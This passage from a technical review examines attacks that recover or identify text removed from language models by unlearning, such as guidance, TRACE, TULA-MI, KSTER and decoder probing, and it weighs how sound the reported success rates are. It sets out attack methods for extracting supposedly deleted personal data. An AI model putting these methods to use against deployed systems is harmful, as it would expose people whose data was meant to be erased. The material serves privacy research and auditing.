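Guidance added about 20 exact answers after retraining, eight after gradient difference and only one after gradient ascent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the damage that most of the approximate methods did to the model. Guidance relies on the two models differing only because of the forget set, but a damaged model gives different probabilities for almost everything. In the extreme case, if a ruined model gave every word the same probability, the formula would rank words exactly as the original model does, and the attacker would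 gain nothing.

Five of the six approximate methods badly damaged the model. After gradient ascent, its recall on the removed answers was 0.24, compared with 0.44 for a retrained model that had never seen them. Wu and colleagues had planned to stop once recall fell to the retrained model's level, but with most methods, a single pass over the forget set pushed it below that level.

The comparison is also not quite fair, because the guidance scale *w* was 2.0 after retraining but only 1.2 after approximate unlearning. A value of 1.2 stays close to the original model's predictions, and it was too small to give the right answer in the earlier medical note example. A larger value might have recovered more after gradient difference, which left the model mostly intact, but it might also have worsened the results for the damaged models by amplifying misleading differences.

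The six approximate unlearning results are on the same scale, and the gain was largest for the least damaged model, which was unlearned with gradient difference. This supports the explanation, but the pattern depends mainly on that model because the other five results are so close together. The experiment does not show that approximate unlearning protects data in general, because most of these models were so badly damaged that a developer would be unlikely to release them.

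### Prefix-free search does worse after retraining

*TRACE* compares retraining with NPO on news sentences from MUSE. The researchers trained the original model for four passes and removed eight sentences at a time. After NPO, the attack recovered 51.25 per cent of the sentences exactly with white-box access and 27.5 per cent with probability access. After retraining, the attack recovered 5 per cent, and average recall was only 0.21.

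Part of this decline occurs because the attacker loses the word list. After retraining, the embeddings of nearly all tokens in the training data differ between the two models, so the attacker has to search almost the whole vocabulary, as with probability access. *TRACE* does not state which kind of access the attacker had to the retrained model, but the fairer comparison is probably between 27.5 and 5 per cent.

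The search also depends on the perplexity gap. A retrained model may assign a removed sentence only moderately high perplexity because it has learned from similar news writing, whereas NPO directly lowers the probability of each removed sentence. A smaller gap would make the sentence harder to find, especially in its first few words, where the search has the most alternatives.

However, the size of the gap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In its main experiments, *TRACE* matched the unlearned model's perplexities to a retrained model's as closely as possible. If it did the same here, the average gap on the removed sentences should have been fairly similar for both methods.

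Random variation between the two training runs could explain much of the remaining difference. NPO makes a small, targeted change to the original model, so most other sentences keep roughly the same perplexity and the removed ones stand out. Two separate training runs, however, may memorise the retained sentences to different degrees. In the earlier table of invented perplexities, the forgotten text scored 0.53. A retained sentence of the same length, with a perplexity of 1.5 under the original model and 4 under the retrained one, would score 0.70. If this happened to 1 per cent of the roughly 6,300 training sentences, some 60 false candidates would outrank the eight real ones.

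*TRACE* explains the decline only in general terms, saying that targeted updates leave stronger traces, and does not measure how much each cause contributes. It also gives no baseline for the retrained case that uses the original model alone. In the main MUSE experiments, a search guided only by the original model's perplexity recovered 3.75 per cent of the sentences from TinyLlama when the word list included retained text. That original model had trained for five passes instead of four, but the figure is close enough to 5 per cent that the retrained model may have added little or nothing.

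### TULA-MI: identifying the removed texts

Du and colleagues' Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack for Membership Inference (TULA-MI) tests whether a text the attacker already has was among those removed. They tried it on the same kind of classifier as their reconstruction attack.

In the strict version, the attacker submits a text with its label and gets one score, such as the loss, from each model. If the two scores differ by more than a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the developer removed the text. The attack needs only two queries and no knowledge of how the models work.

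In the relaxed version, the attacker can also see the models' full outputs, knows the models' design and has a collection of similar texts. They use these to simulate the unlearning many times. In half of the simulations, they train a model on the target text and then make it unlearn that text, while in the other half they leave the target out of training and make the model unlearn a different text. They record the target's scores before and after unlearning, along with the difference, and train a classifier on these to tell the two cases apart. They then apply it to the real models.

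The relaxed version identified more than 18 per cent of the removed texts with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, and outperformed Chen and colleagues' method. But the attacker has to repeat all the rehearsals for each text they test, which would take a lot of computation with a large language model.

The comparison between retraining and approximate unlearning comes from the strict version. Du and colleagues tried three scores, each calculated from the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct label. Confidence is *p* itself, cross-entropy is −log *p*, and what they call hinge is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They counted how many of 64 texts the attack classified correctly before making its second mistake. The table gives averages for Pythia-1.4b.

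| Unlearning method | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.55 | 27.55 | 4.45 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.25 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| NPO | 10.55 | 5.85 | 21.75 |
| Task vector | 13.95 | 4.7 | 18.05 |

Du and colleagues' conclusion that retrained models are more vulnerable to this attack holds only for the cross-entropy score. Retraining leaks the least of the five methods under the other two scores. With only 32 texts, retraining is still the most vulnerable under cross-entropy, but the differences between methods are smaller.

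The scores can disagree because they weight the same change in probability differently. Suppose *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for one text and from 0.999 to 0.9 for another. Cross-entropy rises by 1.5 for the first text and only 0.1 for the second, so an attacker using it would suspect the first. The hinge score falls by 3.6 and 4.7 respectively, so an attacker using it would suspect the second. Du and colleagues do not examine which kinds of change each unlearning method causes, so their results do not explain why cross-entropy suits retraining and hinge suits gradient ascent.

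An attacker who has one of these scores can calculate the other two, so a service cannot protect itself by returning hinge scores instead of losses. If the attacker chose the best score for each method, retraining would still be the most vulnerable, with 27.55 texts against 21.75 for NPO. The difference is modest and comes from one model and one dataset. A real attacker would also have to choose the score and the threshold without knowing the right answers.

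### How the findings fit together

The attacks depend on different features of the new model. Guidance starts from the opening of a removed text and usually chooses among only a few likely words at each step, so it can tolerate some random variation between the models as long as the new one still predicts language well. A retrained model does, because it is an ordinary language model trained without the removed text.

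The attack in *TRACE* starts without the opening of a removed text, so it has to compare a huge number of possible sequences. Random variation does much more harm here, because some wrong sequences score high by chance. Approximate unlearning helps this attacker because it mainly changes how the model handles the removed texts. The image reconstruction by Hu and colleagues also worked much better after a single targeted step than after retraining.

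Even after retraining, an attacker can recover removed text without a prefix if the text is distinctive enough. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed this with short, odd sentences they planted in the training data of small models.

*TRACE* also unlearned more gently than Wu and colleagues did, and guidance might work better on models like its own. To find out, researchers would have to remove the same texts from one original model, once by retraining and once by careful approximate unlearning, and run both attacks on each resulting model with settings tuned for each case.

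On present evidence, retraining protects better than approximate unlearning against an attacker who has both models but knows none of the removed text. It gives much less protection against one who knows how a removed text begins, such as someone with a patient's name and date of birth. The experiments do not show which method is safer against an attacker who already has a whole text and only wants to know whether the developer removed it.

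## What does the comparison show about where information is stored?

The attacks described so far use the differences between two models as clues to the removed text. These differences show where unlearning changed the weights, but they don't establish where the original model stored the information or whether the unlearned model still contains it. For example, if the largest weight changes are in layer 20, it doesn't follow that layer 20 stored the removed facts or that those facts are now gone.

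A changed row in the embedding table shows that unlearning used a text containing the row's token, but not that the row stored a fact, since the model uses the row for "Kuwait" in every sentence containing that word.

### How a fact can outlast its deletion

Suppose a tiny model stores only the birthplaces of a few authors, all in the forget set. An early layer turns each author's name into a number *r*, which is 3 for authors born in Kuwait and −3 for those born in Lima. The last layer multiplies *r* by a weight *w* = 1 and converts the product into the probability that the next word is "Kuwait", which is 0.95 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. The developer then applies unlearning by setting *w* to 0, which makes the probability 0.5 for every author.

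The weight difference lies entirely in the last layer. The early layer, which stores the birthplaces, has not changed, so anyone who can read *r* in the unlearned model can still learn where each author was born.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this. They consider the hidden state *R*, the list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next, just before the output table turns it into word probabilities. A secret *S*, such as a birthplace, shifts the hidden state along some direction by an amount μ<sub>S</sub>, on top of random variation with variance τ². Under their assumptions,

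$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Z* is the next token, and *C* is the text before it. *N*(μ<sub>S</sub>) is the entropy power of the shift, which equals the shift's variance if the shift is normally distributed. ε measures how strongly the output table responds to movement in that direction. With a variance of 9, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 1.66 bits about the secret, while the next token carries at most about 0.001 bits.

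The theorem shows that a model can stop revealing a fact while still storing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real unlearning methods produce such models.

A weight can change during unlearning even if it never held the facts being unlearned. Gradient ascent changes nearly every weight that affected the probability of the forget set, including weights that handle grammar.

### A model edit that reveals its subject

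Model editing changes individual facts in a model, such as which city it names as Alice's home. Locate-then-edit methods pick a layer that seems to hold facts and use a formula to change a weight matrix there. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with the weights from before and after the edit can often work out which fact the developer changed, using an attack called KSTER.

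In the chosen layer, the matrix *W* multiplies a vector *k*, called the key, which the model computes at the last token of the subject's name. The edit adds a matrix Δ*W* that makes this key produce a new output. ROME, a method for editing one fact, uses

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}}{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}$$

where *r* is now the desired change in the output. The matrix *C* summarises the keys of ordinary text and helps to leave other facts alone. If the attacker multiplies Δ*W* by *C*, the inverse cancels, and every row of the result is a multiple of *k*.

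If the key is *k* = (2, 1), *r* = (3, −1), and *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update has rows (0.75, 1.5) and (−0.25, −0.5), which are not multiples of the key. Multiplying the update by *C* gives rows (3, 1.5) and (−1, −0.5), which are both multiples of the key.

To match the key to a name, the attacker puts each candidate name into a stock sentence, runs it through the original model and checks which name's key aligns best with it. This works because the key depends mainly on the name rather than the sentence around it. If the developer edited several facts at once, the number of independent directions in Δ*W* gives the number of edits, and the attacker looks for names whose keys lie in the space those directions span.

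Next the attacker identifies what kind of fact was edited. An edited model assigns a very high probability to its new answer, so the attacker tries sentence templates such as "Alice lives in" and picks the one where editing most reduced the uncertainty about the next word, relative to the uncertainty that remains. The original model completes that sentence with the old answer.

Sun and colleagues tested this on three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models, in per cent, after the editing method MEMIT changed 100 facts at once. CounterFact and zsRE are standard collections of facts.

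| What the attacker recovers | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subjects | 94–99 | 98–99 |
| Correct template, first guess | 47–51 | 8–33 |
| Correct template, among 20 guesses | 94–99 | 55–83 |
| Old answer, first guess | 32–35 | 7–28 |
| Old answer, among 20 guesses | 74–81 | 42–65 |

In the same setting, an attacker who saw only the two models' output probabilities found 58 to 92 per cent of the subjects. Access to the weights therefore helped considerably, at least on the two newer models.

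The candidate lists always included the right name and template, so the attacker only had to choose from a list rather than reconstruct the text. The attacker also needs to know the editing method and an estimate of *C*, though a hundred samples of public text were enough to estimate it. Some failures came from vague subjects. For example, the model treated the band Anaal Nathrakh as something related to a place, so several templates about places competed with the right one.

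KSTER does not show where the model stored the fact. The developer chose which layer to edit beforehand, so the change would be in that layer even if the fact were stored elsewhere. KSTER uses the update to identify the subject, and the old answer comes from the original model, which still has it.

Edits resemble unlearning in purpose, since a developer can use one to overwrite a private fact, and slightly in form. After one step of plain gradient ascent on a short text, the change to each weight matrix is a sum of terms like *r* times *k*, one for each token position. A text of 50 tokens therefore changes a matrix in at most 50 independent directions, out of thousands. But repeated steps and training on retained texts obscure this pattern, as they do for gradient matching, and the terms come from whole passages instead of one name. KSTER's success rates, and the defence with decoy subjects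 that Sun and colleagues propose, therefore apply to formula-based edits and not to the unlearning methods in the earlier experiments.

### Moving one hidden state into a retrained model

Researchers can see when a model retrieves a fact by copying a hidden state from a model trained on that fact into one that was not. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *TULIP* with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned one on all of TOFU and the other on everything except the 5 per cent forget set, so the second is a retrained model in the sense used in the earlier experiments.

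The original and retrained models each received a question from the forget set and the first part of the correct answer, and predicted the next token. The retrained model alone got 61 per cent of the tokens right, because much of an answer follows from grammar or from the question. Kim and colleagues replaced its hidden state at the last position in one layer with the original model's hidden state from the same layer, and ran the remaining layers. This raised accuracy to 100 per cent.

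The retrained model's later layers had never learned about these authors, so the missing words must have come from the transplanted state. Kim and colleagues conclude that the original model has already computed the answer at an intermediate layer, and that its later layers only turn the answer into a word, which the retrained model's later layers can also do. Tokens differed widely in the earliest layer at which the transplant worked reliably.

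The 100 per cent success rate is not very surprising, because a transplant after the last layer would nearly always work. All that remains at that point is a lookup in the output table, which is probably almost the same in both models. The useful finding is that the transplant can succeed at earlier layers, and at different depths for different words.

The depth at which a transplant works doesn't show where the fact is stored. A hidden state is a temporary result for one input, and all the layers before it may have contributed. If a transplant works from layer 18 onwards, the model has retrieved the answer by layer 18, but the weights that hold it could be in layer 5 or spread over a dozen layers. The experiment also doesn't test whether an approximately unlearned model still has the fact, because the original model supplied it.

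### Does finding the answer help a developer remove it?

If the layer where an answer appears matters, unlearning should work best when a developer targets that layer. Kim and colleagues tested this with their own unlearning method, TULIP. It finds the layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to a hidden state partway through the model and checks which word scores highest. For each token in the forget set, TULIP picks the first layer from which the right word keeps scoring highest, and trains the model so that the hidden state there no longer points towards that word.

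Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A higher value means that the two are harder to tell apart. On the 5 per cent forget set, TULIP's forget quality averaged 0.89 over three runs. The next best method, LUNAR, which redirects hidden states towards those that produce refusals, averaged 0.54. Targeting a few layers earlier or later than the located layer gave worse results, and so did using one fixed layer for every token.

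Using the located layers also improved forget quality with other methods. It rose from 0.39 to 0.55 with NPO and from 0.09 to 0.39 with representation misdirection (RMU). RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, pushes hidden states in one layer towards a random direction. Each figure comes from a single run.

In this setting, the layer identified by the logit lens therefore predicted where unlearning worked. This is weaker evidence about where the information is stored, because a loss applied at layer 18 changes the weights in all the layers up to 18. The match may also come partly from the method itself, since the logit lens finds the layer where the hidden state begins to point towards the answer, and TULIP's loss removes that signal. But NPO and RMU also improved, and they use other losses, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

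TULIP was not always best. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B with 10 per cent of the data removed, its forget quality was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for LUNAR. Rounding the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits reduced forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, so some of the information may have survived the unlearning.

### Comparing the two models layer by layer

Another approach is to give both models the same question and find the layer where their hidden states begin to differ. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, using TOFU translated into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in one language, then removed what the models had learned about two authors, or 1 per cent of the data. Their main unlearning method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know"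 to the true answer.

Xiang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and unlearned models' hidden states at the last token of each question. The hidden states were similar through the early and middle layers and diverged in the late ones. They infer that unlearning mostly left the stored knowledge intact and changed how the model turns it into an answer.

The late divergence is weak evidence by itself about where information is stored. At the end of a question, the last layers prepare the first word of the reply. A model that now begins with "I" instead of an author's name has to differ in those layers, whether or not it still stores the fact.

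The same study also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. This separated the two models clearly by layer 10 for questions in Chinese. The separation was weaker for English, although the two versions of the same question still lay well apart. Both results can be true because hidden states share a large common component that keeps cosine similarity high. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the second number separates them. "Nearly unchanged" therefore refers to overall direction, and a small but consistent shift could still matter.

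The language experiments support the inference better. A model fine-tuned in English did badly on questions in German, but its score rose by 61 percentage points when the researchers told it to reply in English. It could evidently process the question and retrieve the fact, but had trouble producing the answer in German. Another model, fine-tuned in Turkish, answered only 11 per cent of the questions correctly in English, but unlearning in English lowered its score in Turkish by 55 points. The languages seem to share much of the mechanism for retrieving a fact, so unlearning in one can block retrieval in another.

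### Putting parts of the original model back

Researchers can test what unlearning did to a model by reversing part of the change. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restores some of the original weights or activations in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B after unlearning by DPO or gradient difference, then measures how far the old answers return.

Restoring a part of the original model can bring an answer back even if that part doesn't store the fact. In the tiny model with the birthplaces, restoring *w* to 1 brings back every answer, although *w* never held a birthplace. Such a test therefore shows that the restored part was necessary for the answer, but the fact could already have been in the unlearned model. A second test would put the same part into a retrained model. If the answer appears there too, the part carries the fact itself, as the hidden states did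 in the transplant by Kim and colleagues. If the answer appears only in the approximately unlearned model, that model must have supplied the rest of the information.

Xiang and colleagues found another way to separate these cases. They made a second unlearned copy of the original model, this time removing different authors. They averaged the difference between this copy's hidden states and the original's to get a direction for unlearning in general. Then, while the first unlearned model answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten, they subtracted that direction from its hidden states in three consecutive layers.

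Changing the unlearned model along this direction restored about 50 per cent of the lost performance in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. The direction came from questions about other authors, so it could hardly have contained the removed facts, and the unlearned model must still have had them. Random changes of the same size restored much less. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers used the forget set to choose the strength of the change. DPO may be easy to reverse because it trains the model to refuse, but the researchers report similar patterns for gradient ascent and NPO.

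### Splitting the information into removed and residual parts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to measure how much information unlearning leaves behind. They give the same text to both models and take the hidden state from each one's final layer, *B* for the original (or base) model and *U* for the unlearned one. The label *Y* records whether the text belongs to the forget set. What the original's hidden state reveals about this label splits into two parts:

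$$I(Y;B)=I^{B}_{\text{unique}}+I_{\text{shared}}$$

The unique part is available only from the original model, so unlearning has removed it. The shared part, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge, is available from either model. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to predict the label, and require the two classifiers to agree. This gives a lower bound. The table shows their results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, where SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. I added the last column, which is the sum of the two parts.

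| Unlearning method | Removed | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

For a retrained model, the residual part was 0.002 bits. The methods came in the same order on a Gemma and a Qwen model.

By the equation above, the sums should all equal the information in the original model's hidden states, which does not depend on the unlearning method used later. But they differ by up to 0.26 bits, so the individual values are rough, although the order of the methods may still be right.

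The measure also captures only whether a text belongs to the forget set. If an unlearned model responded to every forgotten author with the same distinctive refusal, a classifier could easily recognise those texts, and the residual score could be high even if the model had lost every fact about those authors. Goel and colleagues list specific sensitive attributes as future work and leave open which layers hold the information.

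Residual knowledge correlated with the success of two attacks that make an unlearned model reveal its knowledge again. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing a particular direction from the hidden states. A standard membership-inference score correlated less strongly in every case, at 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for removing the direction.

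Both of these attacks work on the unlearned model alone, and the link between residual knowledge and attack success does not extend to attacks that compare two models. Reversed model guidance gained most after retraining, which leaves almost no residual knowledge, and least after gradient ascent, which leaves the most. An audit could therefore find no residual knowledge in the new model even though someone with the old model could recover text by comparing the two.

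### Training a decoder at every layer

Recovering an answer is a more direct test than recognising a forgotten text. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output table for each layer of an unlearned model to generate text from that layer's hidden states. They trained each table on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested it on the other 20 per cent. Their experiments used the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks and models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

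On MUSE, nearly all the methods reduced verbatim recall in the models' normal output, some to almost nothing, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount of text from several layers. In one example, Llama2-7B was asked in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted his stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

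Two studies disagree about RMU. In their audit, Goel and colleagues found that RMU left the least residual knowledge of the five approximate methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that on WMDP, RMU was substantially more exposed to their decoders than NPO or SimNPO. Yet RMU did best on the benchmark's own multiple-choice questions, where lower accuracy indicates better unlearning. It answered 31 per cent correctly, against 42 to 43 per cent for the other two, and guessing would give 25 per cent.

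The studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The audit tested only the final layer, and its classifiers predicted whether a text belonged to the forget set. RMU disturbs the hidden states from one layer onwards, which could scramble the final layer and leave an earlier one readable. The decoders were tested on every layer, and their task was to produce the answer. They are also much larger than the audit's classifiers and can pick up patterns that a simple classifier misses.

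That size is also a weakness. The TOFU forget set has 20 questions about each author, so a random split puts questions about the same author in both training and test data. A decoder could learn an author's country or genre from a training answer and use it on a test answer. The obvious check is to train the same decoders on a model retrained without the forget set and subtract what they recover. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their unlearned models mainly with the original, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovered text the unlearned models had kept and how much the decoders learned or guessed.

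### Recovering information without the original model

Some tests use only the unlearned model and its ordinary output. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MUSE question and found a leakage score of 90.9 after NPO, close to the original model's 96.4. Some of the 64 answers may have been right by chance, because the correct answers are short keywords, and again there is no retrained model for comparison. The researchers also fine-tuned the unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, which raised its verbatim recall score from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 for the original.

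Au and colleagues used a model's refusals to find forgotten questions without access to the original model. These refusals can also spread to questions the developer did not target. When a developer makes a model unlearn the relationship between two companies, the model may start refusing questions about one of them and any other company. This makes the exact pair harder to identify, but it draws attention to the company involved.

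LUNAR unlearns by retraining a single weight matrix. In red-teaming tests, both further training and direct changes to the hidden states brought back many of the facts about invented contracts that Llama-2-7B had appeared to forget. The rest of the model had evidently kept enough of the information to answer once that matrix no longer suppressed the answers.

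## How much do the reported success rates prove?

In its best settings, the attack in *TRACE* recovers about 95 per cent of the removed texts exactly. A text counts as recovered if it appears anywhere in the attack's output, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the output was wrong. The figure also comes from small models that the researchers had trained several times on the texts the attack later tried to recover.

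### What counts as a recovered text

Both main studies count a text as exactly recovered even if the output contains extra words. If the true text is "the patient was treated for chronic asthma", the output "the patient was not treated for chronic asthma" counts as exact. Wu and colleagues say that a successful attack must reproduce the tokens exactly as they appear in the training set, but their formula is looser. Such insertions are probably rare, because a model that has memorised a sentence tends to repeat it without adding words, but the published rates don't show how rare.

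Recall favours long outputs because extra words don't lower the score. In one removed MUSE sentence, a man says his son was like "a glue" for lots of different friendship groups. The attack in *TRACE* reproduced this without the word "friendship", then started the sentence again twice. If each name counts as one word, the output contains 13 of the sentence's 14 words. Its recall is therefore 0.93, which passes the looser threshold of 0.9. But the output has 33 words, so only 39 per cent of it matches the sentence. The F1 score, which combines recall with this percentage, would be 0.55.

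Recall also gives every word the same weight. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the group behind *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, points out that TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words are sensitive. When asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, a retrained model gave the wrong name but repeated the rest of the question, which is enough for a recall of about three-quarters. Average recall on TOFU therefore partly measures how well a model repeats the question.

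The exact-recovery rate avoids this problem but can be too strict. An output that gives a patient's diagnosis in slightly different words would not count as a recovery, although it harms the patient just as much.

An attacker also needs to know how often an output is right. Wu and colleagues score one continuation per prefix, so their recovery rate is the share of outputs that are right. But they used only prefixes of texts that had been in the forget set. An attacker with a list of patients' names would not know which patients had asked for deletion, and the models would write a plausible record for anyone. The best-match scoring in *TRACE* ignores false outputs, so its rates don't measure how often an output is right.

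### Successes and failures in one batch

*TRACE* prints the closest output for each text in the batch of 32 MUSE sentences mentioned earlier. The attack appears to have recovered 24 of them word for word, though readers can't check people's names because the table replaces them with placeholders. That is 75 per cent, below the average of 86.6 per cent for batches of this size, so the printed batch was not an unusually good one. The other eight texts are these.

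| Subject of the removed text | Closest output |
|---|---|
| A survey of firms' sales | The same text with its parts out of order |
| A son who was like "a glue" | The same sentence, one word short and repeated |
| Voluntary price caps in supermarkets | Another removed sentence, about a murder plea |
| Coming off antidepressants | Another removed sentence, about a late star |
| Tablets from a pregnancy advice service | A false statement about a party's finances |
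| The queue at Westminster Hall | Another removed sentence, about virus variants |
| A headline about Manchester City | Another removed sentence, about regional tensions |
| The future of the Commonwealth Games | A longer false statement about a party's finances |

In four cases the closest output was a correct copy of another removed sentence, so the attack had missed the text but had not produced anything false. The two statements about a party's finances are more worrying, because an attacker who believed them would attribute invented figures to a real person. Both seem to be based on a real removed sentence in which a woman says she is "not concerned" about the finances. One adds that the party was "in the black" at the end of 2019, and the other gives precise surpluses for three years.

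The passage about the Commonwealth Games is much longer than the other texts, most of which have one or two sentences. But length alone doesn't make the attack fail, since the attack reproduced most of the long passage on monkeypox, although with different settings and a second-stage search four times as wide.

The table includes only the closest match to each of the 32 removed texts, so it can't show what share of all the output was correct. The search aimed for 48 different openings. If it had completed one text from each, the 24 exact matches would make up half of the output. The real share could be higher or lower, because openings can merge and each round of the second stage can finish two texts.

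The number of texts behind each rate is also small. Most of the main results come from 80 texts, so each text is worth 1.25 percentage points. A true rate of 95 per cent could easily produce a result from 90 to 99 per cent in a sample of that size. On Llama2-7B, the unlearning methods with the lowest and highest rates on TOFU differ by five texts (72 against 77), which is weak evidence about which method leaks more. The large differences, such as 76 texts against 23 for the perplexity-only baseline, are far too big to be due to chance.

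### What a fuller report would contain

Precision is the share of an attack's outputs that are correct. A study could report it with the number of outputs and show how it changes when the attacker keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an attack produces 48 texts, of which 24 are correct. If the correct ones have the 24 highest scores, the attacker can discard the rest and trust what remains. If the scores are mixed, the attacker has 48 fluent texts and cannot tell which are correct. The privacy harm is greater in the first case, even though recall is the same in both.

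The original-only baseline should be as strong as possible and use nothing from the unlearned model, not even a word list. A stricter baseline for guidance would replace the unlearned model with the public pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned to get the original. Anyone can download the pretrained model, and its difference from the original also reflects the removed texts, along with all the retained ones. If guidance worked as well with the pretrained model, the attacker would gain nothing from the developer's update.

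A control pair of models would show how often an attack reports a deletion that never happened. The researchers could train two models on the same full dataset with the examples in a different order, then run the attack as if one were the unlearned model. Any text it reported as removed would be a false alarm. In a second control, the developer would remove different texts and the attacker would look for the original targets, which both models still know. If guidance still improved recovery, some of its gain would come from combining two models rather than from the deletion.

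### Auditing with mislabelled texts

Choosing easy examples can also make unlearning look too successful. Du and colleagues argue that the usual audits do this, and propose a stricter one called U-LiRA+ (Unlearning Likelihood Ratio Attack+). Both U-LiRA+ and the usual audit, U-LiRA, use only the unlearned model to try to distinguish removed texts from texts the model never saw.

For each text, the auditor trains many shadow models. Some train on the text and then unlearn it, while others never see it. The auditor records how confidently each model predicts the text's label and fits a normal distribution to each group of scores. If *s* is the score from the real unlearned model, the estimated probability that the developer removed the text is

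$$P(\text{removed})=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

where μ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> describe the models that unlearned the text, and μ<sub>0</sub> and σ<sub>0</sub> those that never saw it. Suppose the two groups average 2 and 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.5 then gives a probability of 0.73 that the developer removed the text.

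The method fails if the two groups would have similar scores even without unlearning. A model that has learned to recognise cheerful film reviews will label a new one correctly, and as confidently as if it had trained on it. Du and colleagues call this false memory. If an audit can't distinguish new reviews from ones the model trained on before unlearning, its failure to do so afterwards is no evidence that anything was erased.

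U-LiRA+ therefore gives the audited texts wrong labels, which a model can't learn from similar texts. The auditor adds half of the mislabelled texts to the training data, has the model unlearn that half, and uses the other half as the unseen texts.

The researchers report how many removed texts each audit identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of unseen texts. This measure is more informative than overall accuracy. An attacker who is certain about 5 per cent of the removed texts and guesses about everything else is right about 51 per cent of the time. That accuracy looks like failure, even though some people's data is fully exposed.

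With OPT-1.3b fine-tuned to predict a writer's age, U-LiRA+ still identified 17.23 per cent of the texts after unlearning by gradient ascent. The usual audit identified only 1.63 per cent, down from 21.01 per cent before unlearning, which made the removal look nearly complete.

The two audits examine different kinds of text. U-LiRA+ is designed to test the worst case, so its higher figure doesn't mean that 17 per cent of ordinary comments remain detectable. The worst case may still be the relevant one for privacy. The record of a patient with a very unusual history is more like a mislabelled text than an average one, because the model could not have predicted its details from other patients' records.

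The audit would take a lot of compute for a large model, because the auditor has to produce a separate set of shadow models for each audited text, with an original, an unlearned and a retrained version of each model. Du and colleagues chose small classifiers, partly because membership inference lacks reliable measures for text generators.

Recovery experiments could use the same idea by planting unguessable details, such as random telephone numbers, among the texts to be removed. If an attack produced the right number, neither general knowledge nor a familiar style of writing could explain it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted odd sentences for this reason in their small models. TOFU's invented authors serve this purpose only partly, because a model can often guess an author's genre or a parent's profession.

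### Counting leaks over many samples

Most tests of unlearning let the model answer each question once, always picking the most probable token. A deployed chatbot usually samples its words at random, so a user who asks the same question repeatedly gets different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of *k* sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

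Here *S*<sub>j</sub> is the score of the *j*-th answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one. Running a new set of *k* samples for every value of *k* would give noisy results. The researchers instead draw *n* = 200 answers per question and calculate the average over all possible selections of *k* from them. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and *c* of them leak, this is

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

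If 2 of the 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is 0.87, so a test with one answer per question would almost always miss a leak that a persistent user would probably find.

The table gives results for a Llama model with about one billion parameters after unlearning 10 per cent of TOFU. The researchers score each answer with a second model, which checks whether the correct answer follows from it. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

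| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
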